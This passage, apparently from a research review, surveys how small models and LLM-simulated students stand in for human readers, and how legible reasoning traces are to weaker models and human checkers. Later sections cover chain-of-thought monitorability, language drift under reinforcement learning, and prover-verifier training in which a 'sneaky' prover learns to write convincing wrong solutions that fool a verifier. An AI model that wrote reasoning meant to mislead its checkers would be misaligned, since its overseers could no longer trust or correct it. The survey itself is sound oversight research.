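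In practice, it is hard to tell whether to trust the human's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help for the human raters. Even with the best method for each combination, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those from always using the more accurate of the two.

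## Using small models to predict what human readers find difficult

Researchers check a proxy reader, a model that stands in for a human reader, against measurements of people, such as how long they look at each word, how hard they say a passage is, or how many answer a question correctly. A proxy that predicts one of these measurements can fail to predict another.

### Surprisal and reading time

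The usual proxy for reading effort is surprisal. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

Suppose a model reads "The doctor wrote a" and gives "prescription" a probability of 1/4 and "poem" 1/1,024. Surprisal rises by one bit each time the probability halves, so "prescription" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "poem" 10 bits.

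Surprisal should predict reading time if readers also guess what comes next and need extra effort when they guess wrong. To test a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves.

Among early, small models, those that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting readers' behavior. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among larger ones. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on reading times from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, pressing a button to advance, and on eye-tracking data from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit got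 worse with each increase in size.

The larger models were especially bad at predicting reading times for names, other nouns and adjectives. They predicted the words themselves too well, so the words' surprisal was too low to account for the time people spent on them. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, but people take longer to read names than ordinary nouns. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models having learned such words from far more text than any person reads.

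Later work supports this. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) found that the size effect is strongest on the rarest words, which models learn late in training and larger models learn more accurately. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one) and then get worse. It also found that a model can be too small, because it needs a certain capacity to form humanlike expectations at all.

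### Short memories and inner layers

Unlike a person, a model can access every earlier word in its input exactly as it was written. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2022) found that models simulate human reading better when they have less access to the preceding text.

Predicting what readers find difficult may require very little context. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) calculated surprisal by counting words and short sequences of words in large collections of text, then compared it with the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 passages. Counts of single words and word pairs correlated with reading time better than counts of sequences of three to five words. Language models also generally fitted reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions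 most resembled these simple counts.

Michaelov and Levy explain this by the speed of eye movements. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain has to start preparing that movement before it has fully worked out how the previous word fits into the sentence. If they are right, the time people first spend on a word is poor evidence of whether they have followed an argument.

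Large models may still predict human reading difficulty well if surprisal is calculated from their inner layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its prediction normally comes from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied the final prediction step of 21 models directly to their inner layers and calculated surprisal from each layer. When they used each model's best layer, the larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as the smaller ones.

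Larger models tend to have more layers to choose from, which gives them an advantage in this comparison. But the finding doesn't depend on a few layers that happened to do well. On the reading-time data where the size effect had been strongest, typically around 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best last-layer result from any model in its family.

The layer that best predicts reading difficulty depends on the reading task. For one set of stories, Kuribayashi and colleagues had data from button-press reading and from the Maze task, in which people repeatedly choose the more plausible of two next words. For button-press reading, the improvement in fit averaged 23.6 thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood in the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 in the last fifth. For the Maze task, it averaged 1.6 in the first fifth and 31.8 in the last. Even at their best layers, larger models still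 predicted this Maze data worse than smaller ones.

Early layers make predictions similar to those from word-pair counts, which fits Michaelov and Levy's account. In effect, a large model contains a weaker model, but a researcher needs human data to find the layer that best predicts reading difficulty.

Surprisal can also fail on the sentences that confuse people most. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers learn the relationship between surprisal and reading time from ordinary sentences, then use it to predict reading times for sentences like this one. Oh and Schuler cite two earlier studies in which surprisal severely underestimated how much such sentences slow people down.

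### Matching the reader's level

A proxy for a general reader may not be a good proxy for a beginner. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) used eye-tracking data from native speakers of 21 languages who read 12 short encyclopedic texts in English. They compared readers who scored in the top quarter on a vocabulary test with those who scored in the bottom quarter.

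In 10 of 12 models, surprisal's power to predict how long people spent on a word before first leaving it lay in deeper layers for weaker readers than for stronger ones. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that people with smaller vocabularies may rely on context earlier. But the average shift was only 2.4% of the model's depth, and it almost disappeared when they also counted the time spent on later looks at the same word.

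The practical benefit was small. On texts the researchers had held back, word length and frequency alone predicted the weaker group's average time on each word with a typical error of about 9%. In the best case, adding surprisal from an inner layer of Llama 3.1 70B reduced the error to about 8.7%.

A model that predicts reading times only slightly better than word length and frequency do can still be good enough to change how hard a text is to read. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to predict reading times. It explained 35.5% of the variation, compared with 31.4% for word length and frequency. They then used it to steer the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as it wrote short stories. At each step, the small model estimated the reading times of eight possible continuations,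 and the system favoured either the faster or the slower ones.

Twelve native and twelve non-native speakers of English read the stories. They spent less time per word on stories steered towards ease and more on stories steered towards difficulty, and their difficulty ratings followed the same pattern. Most of the effect on reading times came from the choice of words. Readers answered one comprehension question per story, only to show that they were paying attention, and got 94% right. The experiment therefore can't show whether they understood the easier stories better.

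### Estimating how hard a question is

Test developers normally try out new questions on real students, which is slow and expensive and can leak the questions. They often describe the results with the Rasch model, which places students and questions on one scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance.

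Researchers have used language models to estimate question difficulty in several ways. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models role-play a class of students at four skill levels and answer 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national mathematics assessment. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four tests, and separately calculated difficulty from the questions the models got wrong.

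In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) showed models pairs of medical questions and asked which question in each pair candidates would find harder. They converted the choices into a single scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch model but compares two questions. They also had models answer the questions and recorded the probability each model gave the right option.

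| Test | Source of the estimate | Correlation with real difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US national mathematics, grades 4, 8 and 12 | Models predict the percentage of students who will be right | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| | Gemma 2 9B plays 300 students | 0.69, 0.61, 0.74 |
| | Three Gemma models play students, results combined | 0.75, 0.76, 0.82 |
| SAT mathematics | Ratings, average of 21 models | 0.41 |
| | The models' own mistakes | 0.39 |
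| US medical licensing | Ratings, average of 21 models | 0.13 |
| | The models' own mistakes | 0.13 |
| | Open models' comparisons and answers, with simple question features | 0.45 |
| | Ratings by Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 |

The role-play figures are ordinary correlations and those for the SAT and medical tests are rank correlations, so small differences between tests mean little. The three Gemma models that were combined were also the top performers. Averaging all ten models that Acquaye and colleagues tested gave 0.72 to 0.74.

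#### Weak models and strong models told to act weak

Strong models are bad at pretending to be weak. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a low-proficiency student, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on a reading test fell from 95.8% to 95.7%. Strong models' real mistakes don't help much in predicting difficulty either, because there are so few of them. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of models, and it is almost impossible to distinguish such questions by the models' mistakes.

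Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at mathematics simulate students better. The Gemma models, which solved 56% to 83% of the questions themselves, mostly beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 92% and 93%. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B solved about as many questions (81%) as Gemma 3 27B. Its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44, while Gemma's were above 0.70. All of these models were playing students, so the experiment did not test whether a weak model behaving normally does better than a strong model pretending to be weak.

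A model can also be too weak. In Li and colleagues' rating task, Llama 2 7B had an average correlation of 0.04, while the best model, GPT-4.1, had 0.44. Greater ability did not always help, since GPT-5 had only 0.34. GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.47 when the researchers averaged its ratings across several imagined student levels. They attribute the increase to averaging out noise rather than to successful role-play.

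The wording of the task may matter as much as the model. GPT-4o reached 0.55 when Li and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of SAT mathematics questions, but at most 0.15 when Acquaye and colleagues asked it what percentage of students would answer correctly. The cause of this gap is unclear, because Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the right answers and the two studies used different tests. Xiong and colleagues' best judge, Gemma 4 31B, did better when it compared questions than when it rated them one at a time, and 10 to 15 comparisons per question worked nearly as well as 40.

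For the medical questions, it took several weaker, open models combined to match the accuracy of a single rating from Claude Opus 5. The advantage of the weaker models is that an examining board can run them on its own computers without sending secret questions to another company.

#### The right score for the wrong reasons

A model can match students' average score without getting the same questions wrong. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) placed 11 models on the same ability scale as American students in three grades. Some weaker models happened to score near the average student. When the researchers told models to act as an average student in a particular grade, no combination of model and prompt worked across both subjects and all three grades.

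Simulated students also predict people's misunderstandings poorly. In Acquaye and colleagues' experiment, simulated and real students had the same most common wrong answer on only 31% to 47% of questions, when chance would give 20% to 25%. A teacher could use the simulation to find hard questions, but not to learn why students get them wrong.

Woo, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners*, avoid role-play for this reason. Their simulated learner is a set of equations with an explicit memory. Reading a passage strengthens correct ideas and weakens misconceptions, and the learner answers questions only from what it has stored. Adapting the readings to each learner raised accuracy in computer science from 83.4% to 86.5%, with no clear gain in chemistry or biology. But Woo and colleagues themselves chose the numbers in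 the equations and have not calibrated them against real students, so a teacher can't yet use these results to predict what would happen in a classroom.

### Readability formulas and model ratings

Readability formulas are much older and cheaper than any of these methods. The most popular, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

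A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word gets a grade of about 8.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas and five language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch–Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the human ratings. The best formula, Dale–Chall, which counts unfamiliar words, reached 0.37. The language models' correlations were between 0.45 and 0.56.

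Readability formulas can misjudge difficulty because they count long words but don't measure whether the text explains them. For example, most of the formulas put a summary about "acute respiratory distress syndrome" at college level or above. People gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5 for ease, probably because it explained that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease.

A small model seems to be good enough for this job. Mistral 7B's correlation was 0.52, close to the 0.56 of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral's ranking of the summaries was closer to people's. With only 60 summaries, though, the 95% interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.36 to 0.71. Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts and reported these figures for the best one, so they may be slightly too high.

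### Choosing a proxy

The safest rule is to use a proxy only for the human measure against which someone has tested it.

| Proxy | Human measure it predicts at least moderately well | Measure it predicts poorly or that remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal from a small model | Reading time on ordinary text | Poor on sentences that mislead the reader; comprehension untested |
| Surprisal from a large model's inner layers | Reading time and Maze responses, with a different layer for each | Little gain on new texts for non-native readers; comprehension untested |
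| Small model fine-tuned on eye movements | Reading time and perceived difficulty of short stories | Comprehension untested |
| Models playing students | Share of students who answer a mathematics question correctly | Poor on which wrong answer they choose |
| Models comparing questions | Difficulty of medical exam questions | Reasons for candidates' mistakes untested |
| Models rating readability | Perceived ease of science summaries | Reading time and comprehension untested |
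| Learner with an explicit memory | None yet | All untested |

For any other measure, a researcher should first collect some data from the intended readers and check that the proxy predicts those data better than word length and frequency do, since both are easy to compute. None of these experiments tested whether people who find a text easy can also spot a mistake in it, as a supervisor reading a model's reasoning trace must.

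## Measuring whether a weaker model can follow a stronger model's reasoning

A supervisor can read a model's reasoning trace to see how it reached an answer, but only if the supervisor can follow the trace. To measure this legibility, researchers usually either ask a model to rate the trace or give part of it to a weaker model and see whether that model can finish the task. The two methods can give very different results. In one study, a model rated the traces of GPT-OSS-120B 99.7% legible, while in another, GPT-OSS-120B ranked eleventh out of 12 models when weak readers had to use the traces.

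### Asking a model for a rating

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a rating prompt that any capable model can use, to give developers an easy way to notice when a change in training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The rater scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person could read and follow it, and from 0 to 4 on coverage, which is whether it contains every step that person would need to reach the answer. The prompt includes examples in which a question in English asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4.

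| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Complete derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Complete derivation, then a mistaken attempt to correct it | 4 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The mistaken correction does no harm because the scores don't measure whether the reasoning is right. Emmons and colleagues rate only traces that led to correct answers on hard problems. A model may not need the trace to solve an easy problem, and when it fails a hard one, it often writes a confused trace, so the score would partly reflect its ability.

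The rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was tested on good traces that had been deliberately damaged. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps reduced coverage. Undamaged traces nearly always got top marks. Across five models, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Developers can therefore use the ratings to detect gibberish, but the ratings barely distinguish these models from one another.

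A strong rater may also overlook a missing step because it can supply the step itself. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability determines which steps a trace can skip without lowering its score. When they switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, the legibility score of Qwen3 235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, although most other scores hardly changed.

Small differences can still be informative if the rater stays the same. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used this method with GPT-OSS-20B as the rater. Training a model only to answer correctly lowered its legibility by 2.1 points, while training it to write traces that it relied on raised legibility by 1.5 points. *CLORE* (2026) uses a simpler rating and has three commercial models estimate what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant.

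### Giving part of the trace to a weaker reader

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure how much a reasoning trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer. They call this transfer utility.

1. The stronger model solves a problem. The researchers keep the trace if the answer is right.
2. They cut the trace after the third sentence, the sixth, the ninth and so on. Each cut produces a longer opening portion, called a prefix.
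3. A small model receives the problem and one prefix, and continues from there to an answer of its own.
4. The researchers record whether that answer is right, then repeat the test with every other prefix.
5. They convert each prefix's length to a percentage of the full trace, so that long and short traces are comparable, and average the reader's accuracy over the whole trace.

The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. Neither was trained specifically to write reasoning traces, and on their own they solved only 20% to 27% of the problems.

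Suppose a reader works with traces from two models, and the researchers test it at the end of each quarter of the trace.

| Illustrative reader accuracy (%) | First quarter | Second | Third | Whole trace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 57.5 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 32.5 |

The reader always reaches the right answer when given a complete trace from either model, so a test that used only complete traces could not distinguish the two models. Model A's traces help from early on, while Model B's are almost useless until the last quarter, perhaps because the decisive steps all come there.

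The average has an obvious weakness. A trace that stated the answer in its first sentence and explained nothing would score 100. Roytburg and colleagues therefore calculate a second score from the point where the reader first succeeds:

evenness = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln n

Here n is the number of stretches into which they divide the trace, and p is the share of traces on which the reader first succeeds in a given stretch. The numerator is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when first successes are spread evenly. If the reader in the example never loses an answer once it has found it, its first successes with model A fall 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% in the four quarters, for an evenness of 0.99. With model B they fall 10%, 0%, 0% and 90%:

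evenness = −(0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9) / ln 4 = 0.23

A trace that revealed the answer at the start would score 0 for evenness. But in the real data, evenness had a correlation of −0.91 with trace length, so it mostly measures how briefly a model writes.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) test their own model's traces both by rating them and by using them. A judge compares pairs of traces for clarity, and a weaker model is trained on the traces to show how much it can learn from them. The reader in Roytburg and colleagues' test only continues the text it is given, without being trained on it.

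### Accurate models and useful traces

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces by giving 12 open models the same 7,033 problems: 5,000 from mathematics competitions, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. They left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because the developers provide only summaries of their traces. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

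| Model | Accuracy, all subjects (%) | Rank for transfer utility | Average reader accuracy, mathematics (%) | Same, without prefixes that give the answer (%) | Length of mathematics traces (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 581 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 35.9 | 32.3 | 748 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70 | 1 | 60.0 | 43.1 | 2,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 54.9 | 50.7 | 3,456 |
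| Magistral Small | 62 | 12 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 684 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58 | 2 | 57.7 | 58.0 | 4,471 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 1,311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49 | 7 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 593 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its reasoning traces were the second least useful to weak readers. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are opaque to weak ones.

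The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because much of it comes from differences between the subjects. It covers 36 combinations of 12 models and three subjects. The models were most accurate on mathematics, averaging 83%, compared with 57% on logic and 50% on science. The readers did worst on mathematics, partly because they couldn't get answers right by guessing among a few options. Within a single subject, the correlations calculated from the published figures are only about −0.25 for mathematics, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for logic, and with 12 models, any of these could be due to chance.

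The models' traces may also cover different problems. If a model solves only easy problems, its readers see only easy problems, which would make its traces look more useful. Roytburg and colleagues describe using only the 1,761 problems that every model solved. But their check for leaked answers covers 63,531 correct traces, three times as many as 1,761 problems could supply, so it is unclear whether the restriction applies to the main ranking. If it doesn't, easier problems could have raised the rank of OpenReasoning, which came second for transfer utility but solved only 29% of the science questions.

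A model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its traces are useful. On mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of the problems and Kimi solved 93%, but readers did far better with Kimi's traces.

#### Length and leaked answers

Longer traces tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer utility. This could mean that longer traces explain more, or that the score only measures length. Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of each model's score that length predicted and ranked the models again. Pooled over all three subjects, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, and the correlation with accuracy barely changed, from −0.39 to −0.37. But the new and original rankings had correlations of only 0.41 within mathematics and 0.44 within science, so length explains a large part of the original order in those subjects.

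A trace can also help the weaker model simply by stating the answer early. To check for this, the researchers found the first sentence in each trace that gave the right answer, typically 87% to 89% of the way through, and excluded every prefix that contained the answer. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, but Kimi dropped from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. Much of its lead came from giving the answer away, often before checking it. GPT-OSS-120B did no better under this control and came last in both subjects.

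The choice of reader mattered less. Roytburg and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with much stronger readers, including Llama 3.3 70B, and the resulting rankings correlated with those from Phi-3-Mini at 0.74 to 0.93. So a developer could use a small model as the reader when comparing models. The ranking also isn't specific to weak readers, since a trace that leaves out steps is less helpful to a stronger reader too.

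### From following to checking

A reader that can continue an argument may still not be able to tell whether it is correct. Roytburg and colleagues therefore gave three small models complete traces, some correct and some wrong, and asked for a one-word verdict on each. Some of the wrong traces occurred naturally, on problems that most of the 12 models had failed. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted an error in a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

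On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was much better at checking traces from models with high transfer utility. Its F1 score for identifying wrong traces correlated with transfer utility at 0.85 for planted errors and 0.81 for natural ones. After controlling for length, these correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.58, and the second could be due to chance.

Among natural errors in mathematics, Phi-3-Mini rejected 81% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces and 73% of Kimi's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Zhou and colleagues found that weak judges miss more errors from stronger generators. But Kimi is nearly as good at mathematics as GPT-OSS-120B, so the way a model writes out its reasoning may matter as well as its ability.

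The other two verifiers give less support. For OLMo 3 7B, the correlation was 0.84 on planted errors but only 0.14 on natural ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, it was negative on planted errors, but that model's balanced accuracy was 40%, which is worse than chance. On the logic puzzles, higher transfer utility mainly went with fewer unjustified objections from Phi-3-Mini rather than more errors caught.

On the science questions, no link with transfer utility remained after controlling for length. For example, the share of Phi-3-Mini's objections to planted errors that were justified had a correlation of 0.77 with transfer utility, but this fell to −0.09 with the control. Longer traces were more useful, and objections to them were more often justified, which was enough to produce the initial correlation.

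The null result probably occurred because the verifiers couldn't do the task. Their balanced accuracy on science was between 51% and 57%, and no property of a trace can predict much about verdicts that are close to guesses. A small model can redo a multiplication or test whether one logical statement follows from another. But if a trace gives the wrong value for a physical constant, the verifier can catch the error only if it has already learned the right value, which a more detailed trace will not supply.

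A reader that only continues the trace can accept the stated fact without checking it, and the fact will usually be true because the researchers measured transfer utility on correct traces. High transfer utility on science questions therefore partly reflects knowledge that the reader gets from the trace, which helps it answer the question but not check the reasoning. Bowman and colleagues' participants faced the same knowledge gap on MMLU.

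### Whether people agree

Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, and they acknowledge that legibility for models could differ from legibility for people. Transfer utility, like surprisal, needs to be tested against human readers before anyone uses it to predict what people can follow.

The closest human evidence comes from a study of traces as training data. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small models on four kinds of trace and separately asked people to rate the traces. The questions were about which events in a person's life overlapped, and the text supplied the facts. DeepSeek-R1 produced the raw traces, GPT-4o-mini turned these into summaries and into explanations of the answer, and a program wrote the fourth kind by picking out the relevant facts. A separate group of 25 people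 rated each kind, and each person saw five examples.

| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | "No major gaps" (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) | Accuracy of models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 | Generally in between |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 | Generally in between |
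| Written by a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 | Among the lowest |

People found the raw traces hardest to follow and the programmed traces easiest, but the raw traces were the best training material and the programmed traces were among the worst. Judging legibility by how much a weaker model learns, as Tang and colleagues do for one of their measures, would have put these traces in nearly the opposite order from the human readers' ranking.

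This does not show that transfer utility would also disagree with people. DeepSeek-R1 came third on transfer utility, but continuing a trace is a different task from training on thousands of them. The questions were also easy enough for ordinary readers to answer from the facts alone, so a long trace full of second thoughts could only hinder them. On a hard problem, people might want the extra detail. Bhambri and colleagues suggest repeating the study with experts on mathematics or programming.

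In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ran a small comparison of people and models as readers of the same material. They removed explicit answers from complete traces and passed the traces between five models. On medical calculations, sharing traces raised how often the models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%, including cases where they all made the same mistake. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers then rated traces from four sources, and gave better ratings to the sources that produced more agreement among models.

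Four sources are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on what the model readers have to do. The five models reached the right answer 39% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 38% of the time with DAPO-Qwen-32B's, so the two were almost equal in accuracy, which is what transfer utility measures. But people rated GPT-OSS-20B's traces as much less clear.

People's ratings are an imperfect standard too, since a person can feel that they have followed a trace without understanding how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed steps in traces to find out which ones influenced later steps, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. A better human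 test would give people the same prefixes or wrong traces as the small models and measure what they can do with them.

### Language drift under reinforcement learning

Model readers can also show whether training changes how a model writes. Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies language drift, in which a model's wording moves away from ordinary human language. A mild case is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Drift can also affect meaning. One of their trained models referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

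One study compared reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Three small base models were each trained on school mathematics problems five times with each method. Three other small models then read the first part of each reasoning trace, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10%, and guessed how it would end.

Sullivan and Koller did two things differently from Roytburg and colleagues. They hid the original question so that a reader couldn't solve the problem without the trace. They also counted a guess as successful if it matched the writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong, so that the score measured whether the reader had followed the trace rather than how good the trace was.

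Each legibility gap in the table is the area between the reader-success curves for the two training methods. A negative gap means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

| Base model | Accuracy before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | Legibility gap | Gap at similar accuracy | Gap with sibling models as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
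| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did, but not Qwen's. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen already being able to solve most of the problems and mainly having to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to discover new behavior, which brought new ways of writing with it. This is plausible, but it rests on one exception among three models, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting ability. A gap could also arise without strange wording, since a trace that leaves its decisive calculation to the last line would be hard to predict from the first 90%.

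The sibling readers started from the same base model and had the same training, but with different random choices. For Llama and Gemma, siblings trained with reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than siblings trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning runs seem to have changed the models' reasoning in different ways. If this also happens in larger models, a developer can't assume that a monitor trained like the model it watches can follow that model's reasoning.

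Sullivan and Koller also prove that reinforcement learning of this kind permits unlimited drift and that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. The second result sounds as though clear reasoning must cost performance, but it depends on how they define drift:

drift = average of ln(probability in human language / probability from the model)

The average is over traces and answers as people would write them, and in human writing every answer has some probability, including wrong ones. A model that reasoned in ordinary English and always answered correctly would give wrong answers zero probability, which would make its drift infinite. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift in this proof, but argue that this still counts as a change in what the trace means. The proof therefore leaves open whether a model can be both highly capable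 and easy to read, and their experiments did not test this.

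## Training a strong model to write for a weak checker

If reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning harder to follow, a developer could try training the model to write more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. They call the model that writes the solutions the prover, because it has to get the smaller model to accept its answer as correct.

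The idea came from a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues, whose provers only had to argue for "yes" on yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and colleagues were the first to use it for worked solutions to mathematics problems, but this came with a loss of accuracy. Two methods from 2026 are meant to give the same benefit without that loss.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Kirchner and colleagues started with a prover from the GPT-4 family, already trained on a variety of mathematical texts, including human-written solutions. They then trained it on school word problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The prover became very good at the problems, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

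To measure the effect on readers, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They had to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer, and guess if they ran out of time. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score about 50%. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

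Before this training, the contractors could reliably tell the prover's right solutions from its wrong ones. As training went on, they became slower and less accurate. The decline was greatest on problems the prover often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

Some of this decline may come from how the researchers defined a correct solution. Their definition depends on the final answer, while the contractors judged the whole text. If a contractor rejected a garbled solution that happened to end with the right number, the researchers would apparently count this as a mistake, even though the rejection was reasonable.

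### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues want the prover's solutions to meet two conditions, which they borrow from theoretical computer science:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those by a similar prover that is trying to fool it.

If v is the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, these become:

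completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and v = 1

soundness: for every problem and every wrong solution that such a prover could write, v = 0

Soundness is a much stricter requirement than a high true negative rate. A verifier's true negative rate measures how often it rejects the mistakes a generator happens to make, while soundness also covers mistakes a prover chooses because the verifier misses them. No real model accepts every correct solution or rejects every incorrect one, so the researchers aim for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool.

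The training uses problems with known answers and goes in rounds:

1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
2. The prover attempts the verifier's problems. The verifier learns from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to give the right ones higher scores.
3. The prover then practises on its own half of the problems by reinforcement learning. For each attempt, the prompt gives it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it should write a convincing solution that is wrong.
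4. The researchers add some of the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models to their original state and begin the next round.

Only the examples carry over from one round to the next. The new verifier learns from the examples that fooled the old one, so the sneaky prover has to find new tricks and the helpful prover has to convince a stricter verifier. Unlike the judge in a debate, the verifier sees one solution at a time, and no opponent points out the solution's flaws.

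#### The reward

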